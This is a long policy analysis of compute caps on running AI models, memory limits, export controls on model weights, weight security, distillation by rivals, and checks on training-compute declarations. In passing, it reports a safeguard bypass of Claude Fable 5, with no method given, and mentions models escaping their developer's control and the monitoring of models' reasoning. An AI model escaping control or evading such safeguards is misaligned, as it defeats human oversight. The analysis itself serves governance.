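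Extra computation at this stage can also replace some training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it can be used to work out who would gain from the exchange. Suppose the large model has a trillion parameters and the small one 100 billion, an answer is 1,000 tokens long, and the small model needs 1,000 attempts to match the large one:

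- one answer from the large model: 2 × 10^12 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP
- one answer from the small model: 2 × 10^11 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP
- training compute saved: about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP
- answers before the saving runs out: about 500 million

A popular chatbot gives that many answers quickly, so its owner would do better to train the large model. A group that wanted only a million very good answers would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate them, a fifth of what it used for training, and would stay below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in force. Training thresholds are therefore weakest against a developer with a few valuable questions, which could include questions about weapons.

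### How many instances a cap allows

At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 50 tokens a second needs:

2 × 100 billion × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

If a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the figure Aguirre proposes, applied to the peak capacity of the chips, it would allow about 100,000 H100s. Chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data. At an assumed utilisation of 10%, they would do 10^19 FLOP/s of useful work, enough to run a million instances of a model. Running 168 hours a week, those instances would work as many hours as 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks. How much they get done in that time depends on the model.

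The number of instances that a given amount of compute can run depends on the model and how people use it. The estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token leaves out attention, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate at 2 × layers × width × tokens of context. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, reading a context of 100,000 tokens, attention adds 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token to the 2 × 10^11 in the original estimate.

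| Model and use | FLOP/s per instance | Instances under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, short context | 10^13 | 1 million |
| The same model, 100,000 tokens of context | 1.8 × 10^13 | 560,000 |
| 50 billion active parameters, short context | 5 × 10^12 | 2 million |
| 40 billion active out of a trillion, short context | 4 × 10^12 | 2.5 million |

A cap on FLOP/s doesn't fix how many instances of a model a company may run. Under the same cap, halving the number of active parameters doubles the number of instances, and raising utilisation from 10% to 30% triples it. A legislator who wanted to allow no more than a million instances would have to base the cap on the smallest model that could do the work they were worried about, and lower it whenever someone built a smaller one that could.

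### Memory

Memory often limits the number of instances before arithmetic capacity does. To produce a token, the chips have to read all the weights the token uses, so operators serve many users in the same pass to avoid repeating the reads. But each session needs its own working memory, called a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token so far.

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which leaves 440 gigabytes for the cache. If the model stores 1,024 pairs of 16-bit values per layer for each token, a common way to save memory, the cache grows by 0.33 megabytes per token over 80 layers. A session with 10,000 tokens then needs 3.3 gigabytes and one with 100,000 tokens needs 33, so the server has room for 134 short sessions or 13 long ones. A cluster at the cap has 12,500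 such servers. It could hold about 1.7 million short sessions, more than the million in the arithmetic above, but only about 160,000 long ones, fewer than the 560,000 in the table.

Agents that work on a task for hours tend to have long contexts, so the number that can run at once depends more on memory than on FLOP/s. An operator near the cap could switch to chips with the same speed and twice the memory. Each server would then hold 32 long sessions instead of 13, with no change in the operator's total FLOP/s. A rule meant to limit the number of working agents should therefore count memory as well as speed.

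### Where a limit could apply

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human applies its cap to individual AI systems rather than companies. It would also require developers to report compute use starting at 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s or 10,000 instances of the model above. At first, developers would send regulators good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, they would have to attach a cryptographically confirmed figure to every output. Clusters above 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.

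The cap's strictness depends on how compute is counted. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the "Inference Compute Rate" as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. This includes any computation that could have changed the output, even by other models, since a human last significantly changed the input. A million customers' separate chats therefore count as a million systems, each using a ten-millionth of the cap, while a million agents that pass work to one another count as one system. But the same appendix approximates the rate of a model in steady use by the total speed of the cluster that runs it, which would count all the customers' chats together. The two readings give enormously different results for a large chatbot company, and a statute would have to choose one.

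Counting linked computation fits Aguirre's purpose better, because he is worried about a runaway machine intelligence, not a chat service with many users. But it leaves a gap, because two groups of agents count separately if a person rewrites the first group's output before the second receives it. Regulators would have to decide how much rewriting is "significant".

Aguirre's other cap, 10^27 FLOP, would also restrict running, because it covers all the compute behind an output, including both training and running the model. An agent system that builds on its own earlier work at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. If training its model had taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach the cap in less than 12 days. A single chat at 10^13 FLOP/s would take over 300,000 years to use the remaining 10^26 FLOP.

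MIRI's draft international agreement instead limits the size of unmonitored clusters. Large data centres can keep running models under inspection, while anyone may own a small cluster without telling the inspectors. If the limit were 16 H100s, a cluster of that size could run 160 instances of the 100-billion-parameter model at 10% utilisation, or 26 with long contexts. It would need about five years at 40% utilisation to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the training caps compared earlier. Such a rule would barely affect ordinary users of a commercial service, but its success depends on finding hidden clusters.

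The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* focuses on AI development. According to Semafor, it proposes that the United States and China together pause frontier AI research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. Semafor's writer adds that today's models could drive years of economic growth if there were enough data centres to run them. Such a plan still has to address how existing models are run, because a company can use them for AI research. It would need to limit the share of compute used for research or include a way to see what the running instances are doing.

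Companies that rent out chips or sell access to models would enforce a limit per customer. They already meter their customers for commercial reasons. For example, when Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model in July 2026, it let some subscribers use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A legal limit of 10 billion tokens a day would let one customer run about 2,300 instances of the 100-billion-parameter model continuously. For a customer that rents chips to run its own model, the equivalent limit would be about 230 H100s.

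Such a limit works only if the provider knows who its customers are. Ansari points out that a company renting chips for a big training run is large and easy to identify, whereas requests to a running model are small, numerous and often sent by software. If each account were limited to 10 billion tokens a day, a customer who wanted to run a million instances would need about 430 accounts. The provider could look for accounts that behave alike, but it would then have to examine what people ask. Ansari considers monitoring every query a greater threat to privacy than monitoring every training run.

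### Which controls are ready

Ansari's survey covers twenty ways to monitor how people run models, verify what providers report about it, or enforce limits on it. It rates each by how ready the underlying technology is: already used commercially by a major provider, two to three years away, five to ten years away, or only an academic idea. The evidence comes from research papers and the documents of four vendors, and where the two disagree, Ansari takes the more cautious view.

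Fifteen of the twenty received the best rating. The rating reflects whether the technology exists, not whether a regulator could rely on it. For instance, a meter built for billing could qualify even if the company that owns it can change the readings.

Ansari considers who might try to defeat each control, classifying possible opponents by three levels of capability and four roles: the model's developer, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. The favourable ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. None of the twenty controls is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A company or state that controls the servers can lie about which model it is running or tamper with the proof. Fine-tuning can remove any safeguards that the developer trained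 into the model, although checks on the provider's platform may survive.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person also rated seven of the twenty controls. The second rater agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, one of which was monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari warns against making much of either figure with so few cases.

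On this evidence, a government could already limit how domestic companies run their models if it has some leverage over those companies. But in an agreement between rival states, each would worry most about a highly capable state running its own models. Aguirre's cap is meant for that situation, so it would also need inspectors or controls in the chips.

### Ordinary users, efficiency and home computers

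A cap on how much a model is run in total would affect popular services first, even if their users were harmless. Epoch AI's early figure for OpenAI was 100 billion tokens a day, or 1.16 million a second. With the 100-billion-parameter model at 10% utilisation, that takes 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s of capacity, about 2% of Aguirre's cap. A service a hundred times as large would need more than twice the capacity the cap allows. If regulators added up all its customers' use, the company would have to raise prices, ration access or switch to a smaller model, while a small group with a dangerous project could stay far below the cap. Counting only linked instances would spare most users and mainly restrict large groups of agents.

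Efficiency gains are a harder problem, because they let more instances run under the same cap. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of inference fell by 90% over 18 months, or 4.6-fold a year. Some of that came from cheaper chips and competition, which don't change how many instances a cap in FLOP/s allows. *The Price of Progress* put the part due to better methods at about threefold a year. At that rate, a cap that allows a million instances today would allow 27 million equally capable ones after three years. To hold the number at a million, the government would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 3,700 H100s. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his caps for this reason, and thinks they would still provide valuable time.

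Eventually, a capable enough model will fit on a machine that no regulator would count. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, ran Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop in November 2026. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes. At 20 tokens a second, it would use about 10^12 FLOP/s, so it would take more than 90 million laptops running it at that speed to reach Aguirre's cap.

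The delay before home hardware can run an equally good model depends mostly on the original model's size. At 4 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model needs 50 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes. If better methods also cut memory needs threefold a year, an equally good model would fit on the card in about five months. Matching a trillion-parameter model would take two and a half years. Both figures assume that someone publishes the smaller model's weights, and storing weights at 4 bits loses some quality.

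Home hardware undermines some limits more than others, because a laptop can run a strong model but not a million instances of one. A rule meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone fails once a model with that ability can run on a laptop. A rule meant to stop one company from running a huge AI workforce can still work, because the company would need a data centre. Ansari's ratings cover only models that large commercial providers run, so they don't support controls on home computers.

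### The June 2026 suspension

The US government stopped two models in June 2026 without setting a limit on computation. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

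The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce had fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to particular customers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One was a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served, or how a rule about certain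 countries could cover foreigners from every country.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends prompts and gets answers, without seeing the weights or the source code. The essay in Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copycat. The essay argues that this reply is weak, since the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as such a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

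*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. It separates three things the government might control. The weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Control over all access is the hardest to justify. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

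Compute appears to have played no part in the order. The letter named two models and, in the published accounts, gave no threshold. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). On 26 June Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), while Fable stayed offline. Both models had the same training compute, so the decision depended on who would use the model.

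The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that it made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker models of its own, could reproduce the one working exploit. It then trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, and Fable came back the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed that the controls had been relaxed.

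The order took effect within hours, which no compute cap could do, and it could respond to a flaw discovered after release. But it was harder for other companies to plan for, because a developer can calculate in advance whether it will exceed 10^20 FLOP/s but not whether it will receive an order like this one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, including the FRONTIER Act's sponsor Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick which criteria he had used and whether he had tested rival models against them. Kessler later said that letters imposing such orders don't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

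The recall also hurt many bystanders. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the controls could also apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the models, since a foreign employee might be using the models through them.

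Anthropic's draft federal bill would set a much higher bar for stopping a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a judge could suspend a model only over an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other official or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The bill still might not prevent a repeat of the June shutdown, because Commerce formally imposed only a licence requirement for foreigners, and Anthropic itself switched the models off for everyone else.

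## Limiting the copying of model weights

Copying a model takes almost no computation. Training may take months and 10^26 FLOP, but it produces a file that a computer can duplicate without repeating the training. Whoever has the copy can run it on their own hardware and ignore the developer's rules. A compute limit therefore affects copying only indirectly. Lawmakers can use training compute to decide which weights to restrict, or they can restrict the hardware on which someone could run a copy.

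Hardware limits can't easily stop someone from running a copied model, because one copy needs so few chips. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. Two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for the weights and about 85 sessions of 10,000 tokens at once, if each session needs the 3.3 gigabytes calculated earlier. At $2 per chip-hour, the 16 chips cost $32 an hour to rent, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. A limit strict enough to stop anyone from running a single copy would also affect many small companies and university departments.

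### The AI Diffusion Rule

The main attempt to restrict weights according to training compute was the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule's text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warned in its preamble that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected large economic benefits if trustworthy companies ran the models under secure conditions, so the rule required licenses for exports instead of banning them.

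The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), the rule imposed the first American export controls on AI models. Few models would have been covered at first. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models above that threshold at two.

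BIS (2025) required a licence to send covered weights to any country. BIS would normally have refused one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Because headquarters mattered more than location, BIS would probably have refused a licence for an Indian company's office in Paris, but an American company could have stored its own weights in Brazil without one if the data centre met certain security standards. Companies from the allied group could also have given permanent foreign employees access without a licence, which the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models at first did not allow.

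The rule also covered weights produced abroad if the data centre that trained the model used chips under American export control. In an example from Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, a Chinese company that had trained such a model in China would have needed an American licence to pass the weights to another Chinese company there. BIS would have had great difficulty detecting such a transfer, let alone preventing it.

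The rule still covered a foreign-made model after fine-tuning or quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Otherwise, a company could have changed the weights slightly and claimed to have a new model. Approved data centres outside the allied group could fine-tune a covered model using up to 25% of its original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $35 million of H100 time.

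Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* noted that published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. BIS also exempted a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than it takes to train a model as capable as the best published one. For example, if matching the best published model took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt, presumably because restricting it achieves little when anyone can download something as good.

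This adjustment works poorly when the best published model is very efficient. If matching that model takes only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold stays at 10^26. A closed model with the same ability that was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is still controlled, although anyone can download an equally capable one. The exemption for publication also had the odd result that a company needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign customer, but not to give them to the whole world.

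Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned how well the controls on weights would have worked. People often date the rescission to that announcement, but BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

### American and Chinese controls at the end of 2026

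The United States no longer has a general export control on model weights. The Commerce Department can still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's claim of authority over models and access to them as novel.

The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule restricts hardware instead of model weights. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's total is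 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but they could hold 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The threshold therefore makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model in a rented data centre abroad, but the company could still run many copies of existing models there.

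China has proposed to control weights directly. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or licenses. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these tests:

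- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

The compute test would not yet apply to any model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. Four recent models have more than 2 trillion parameters. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion = 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching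 10^26 FLOP with such a model would take about 175 trillion tokens.

The parameter test therefore suits Chinese models better, but a developer can easily avoid it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to plan for because the draft names no ranking body and counts several kinds of ranking, including by how many requests a model receives. A company might not know whether it needs a licence until someone publishes a ranking.

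The Chinese draft would require a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad. No one would need a licence for foreigners to use the same model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights to a foreign user as an example, and stresses that registration is not permission. Selling control of the technology to a foreign owner also requires registration. ChinaTalk connects this rule to the AI start-up Manus, which Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

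The draft exempts technology that is already public, which includes model weights that have been released, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers their first release. The ministry also lists open-sourced technology among the cases that might get "automatic authorization", which would be unnecessary if that technology were wholly exempt. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final.

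### Security for stored weights

Export licensing stops law-abiding companies from giving weights to unapproved customers, but it doesn't prevent theft by outsiders or employees. The Diffusion Rule therefore set security standards, which were to apply from January 2026, for data centres abroad that held covered weights.

Operators would have had to follow the "High" security baseline that the US government uses for its sensitive cloud services, and have an accredited outside body certify their compliance every year. They would also have had to keep weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff who could enter unescorted, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal. The server area would have had to be windowless, and the site would have needed either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

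Such standards mainly stop outsiders with modest resources and hinder dishonest employees. They offer less protection against a foreign intelligence service. Because this was an export rule, a company that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing did not have to meet them.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than the answers it normally sends out, so an operator can slow the copying of weights by limiting how fast data may leave the place where they are stored. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

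| Model file | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | Rate that takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 46 days | 0.25 Mbit/s |
| 100 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 9 days | 0.05 Mbit/s |

The Diffusion Rule contained a limit of this kind. For every connection through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, the operator had to determine the outgoing data rate needed for the connection's proper purpose and cap it at that rate. If someone could copy out the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API, secured against attempts to extract the model. For the trillion-parameter model, copying the weights in six months takes about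 half a megabit per second. Compressing the file to half its size halves the copying time, so an operator should calculate the limit for the smallest version that would still be useful.

A limit on total traffic can't protect the model weights of a large public service. OpenAI once produced 100 billion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token of English text, that comes to about 37 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in two and a half days. A service of that size has to rely on its narrow API for protection, because the operator can make sure that the API returns only answers.

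Developers need to move weights quickly, for instance to open a new data centre, so an operator must keep a fast channel for approved transfers. The security of the weights then depends on who can approve a transfer. Limits on network traffic also do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so they only make sense together with guards and staff vetting.

### Weights that run only on approved chips

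A developer can encrypt the weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key. Since a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, the developer must release the key only to approved chips. The chip's manufacturer puts a unique secret into each chip at the factory. When an operator loads the model, the chip uses that secret to sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. The developer's server checks the signature and sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can use. The weights then exist in readable form only in the chip's protected memory.

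The H100 already supports the basic technique, known as confidential computing. A law could require it for every model above a training-compute threshold and list the chips that may receive decryption keys. That would make copies much less useful to someone with unapproved hardware. It would also allow a kind of recall, because the developer could stop issuing keys to a customer who broke the rules.

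The scheme fails if anyone gets hold of an unencrypted copy, and the developer may well have one from training. It also relies on chips that can withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and unlimited time. Like the controls that Ansari surveyed, locked weights would therefore be more useful against a careless customer or an ordinary criminal than against a rival government.

Foreign customers might have political reasons to reject weights that need a key from a server in the United States. The US government could use that server to switch off copies running in French data centres. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned after the June shutdown that an American power to switch models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

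### Training a rival on a model's answers

A competitor doesn't need a model's weights if it can train its own model on the original model's answers. This training produces new weights, so licences and encryption for the original weights don't apply to them. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have controlled the new model only if its own training had reached the compute threshold.

Training a model on another model's outputs can take little compute. In September 2026, according to another ChinaTalk article, an extraction campaign by Alibaba against Anthropic's Claude models involved 151 million exchanges. If each had 1,000 tokens, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take 6 × 100 billion × 151 billion ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. A competitor still has to train a base model first.

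The article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, of how much Chinese companies gain by training on American models' answers. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. By IFP's estimate, the training recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP had little evidence to calibrate this figure, but it implies that control of the weights protects only about half of the lead that the extra compute would otherwise give.

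Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data that competitors collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Resellers in China offer access through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

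A model's programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. A customer who uses a model to write software has to see the code and often the commands that the model runs. A competitor can test whether the code works and train on the successful examples without seeing the reasoning behind them. To prevent this, a company would have to restrict who may use its best models and so lose customers.

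### Restricting open release

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model, but the company can't delete the weights from other people's computers. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on the hosting site Hugging Face. If Alibaba removed every Qwen file it hosts, the downloaded copies and the models built from them would remain.

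A government could prohibit publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or require tests first and prohibit publication only for models that fail. It could also make developers wait, for example by offering the model through an API for six months while others look for dangers. A delay postpones the final decision until there is some experience of how people use the model. It also gives software companies time to fix weaknesses that the model can find.

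One argument for open weights is that they benefit the people who use them. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, explains that businesses can run such models on their own servers, which gives them more control over their data and costs, and can adapt them to particular tasks. A hospital, for example, can process patient records without sending them to a foreign company. Researchers, including those who work on safety, can examine a model's inner workings, which they can't do through an API. A government or supplier also can't take the model away. In mid-2026, Chinese models, many of them open, handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models.

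Restrictions in one country may also achieve little. National Law Review cites assessments by US government evaluators, who put the leading Chinese open models six to eight months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. If American companies had to stop publishing weights while Chinese ones continued, anyone who wanted an open model would download a Chinese one. Ansari cites research concluding that restricting open weights without matching controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. This could change if China's draft ends up requiring permission for new releases.

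These arguments are strong for abilities that people can already download, but much weaker for a new ability to help make a pathogen. A single release would give everyone that ability permanently, and a six-month delay might be long enough to prepare some defence. Testing a model before its weights are published is therefore more valuable than testing one that will stay behind an API, where the developer can still correct a mistake.

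Regulators could use training compute to decide which models to test, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high today. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights within days. On ChinaTalk's figures, Kimi K3 and every other Chinese model released by October were below 10^26 FLOP, so a rule that required tests only above that threshold would not have applied to Kimi K3.

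## Checking declarations and finding undeclared training runs

The compute figures for Kimi K3 and its Chinese rivals are outsiders' estimates. A regulator needs more reliable figures to enforce a threshold, and it starts with the developer's own declaration. That declaration may be late or understate the compute used, and a dishonest developer may not submit one.

### When to notify and what to send

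A provider in the EU has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues tried to work out when a developer knows this. Three to twelve months before training, when the developer plans its computing infrastructure, it has only a rough parameter count and a maximum compute budget. One to three months before, it chooses the model's design and the amount of data. Two to six weeks before, it trains small trial models to predict how the large one will behave. It commits the chips between a few days and two weeks before training starts.

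They recommend notifying at this last stage, when the developer has a good estimate but hasn't yet used most of the computation. The legal deadline allows later notification. A company that commits 10,000 H100s five days before the start and then takes the full two weeks would notify on the ninth day of training, after about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the Act also requires notification "without delay", so the Commission could object to a company that waits for no reason.

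Some developers may no longer have a clear start date for training because they keep training the same model. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers notify when they commit to a training programme that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period, but don't specify how long that period should be. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a model has reached 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 4 × 10^23 a month. The model will cross the threshold in five months, so the notice is due now if the period is six months, or in two months if the period is three.

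The notice must give the estimated compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Erben and colleagues would ask for enough detail to let officials redo the calculation:

- the number and type of chips for each stage of training, and possibly the network between sites if there are several
- the expected utilisation and the number format
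- the method of estimation and its assumptions, such as the model's design, the amount of data and the rate of hardware failures
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timetable with milestones and an expected end date

They cite Meta's paper on Llama 3 as a good example of such documentation, although it lacks a timetable and full information about the training data.

A company whose models fall below the threshold does not have to send a notice, but it must still document each general-purpose model's compute, training time and energy use. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can request these records and check them even when it has received no notice.

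Erben and colleagues point out that before a model exists, its provider will find it difficult to argue in the notice that it poses no systemic risk, though the provider can compare the planned design with existing models. The extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the provider's arguments. According to the Commission, the duties end when the provider learns that its arguments have been accepted. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

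### Checking the declared total

The easiest check compares the two counts described earlier, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, whereas the counts can differ by a factor of two even when a company reports honestly. For gaps between two and ten times, the regulator has to use its judgement. A company whose hardware count is 9 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, without reaching a tenfold gap. It therefore makes sense for the regulator to question a company at a much smaller gap when the two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

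Suppose a company declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Its documents also show that it had 10,000 H100s for 52 days and give a utilisation of 40%:

- declared total: 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- chip time: 10,000 × 52 × 24 ≈ 12.5 million GPU-hours
- implied total: 12.5 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

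The total estimated from the chips is three times the declared total, which would put the model above the threshold. The regulator should first ask how many times the company trained the model on its data. If the company made three passes over 10 trillion tokens but counted only one, that would explain the whole difference, and it would have to correct its declaration.

The next step is to check whether the 40% utilisation figure was measured or assumed. The declared total would be right only if utilisation averaged 13% over the 52 days, but large language models normally achieve 20 to 60%. Repeating calculations to save memory can't explain the gap, because it adds at most a third to the hardware-based count. Without those repeats, the total would still be at least 1.35 × 10^25.

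The regulator should also ask for a list of everything else that ran on the chips. If training took 17 days and failed experiments took the other 35, the declaration was correct. If the company spent those 35 days generating private synthetic data for the model, that computation counts and the company should have notified the Commission.

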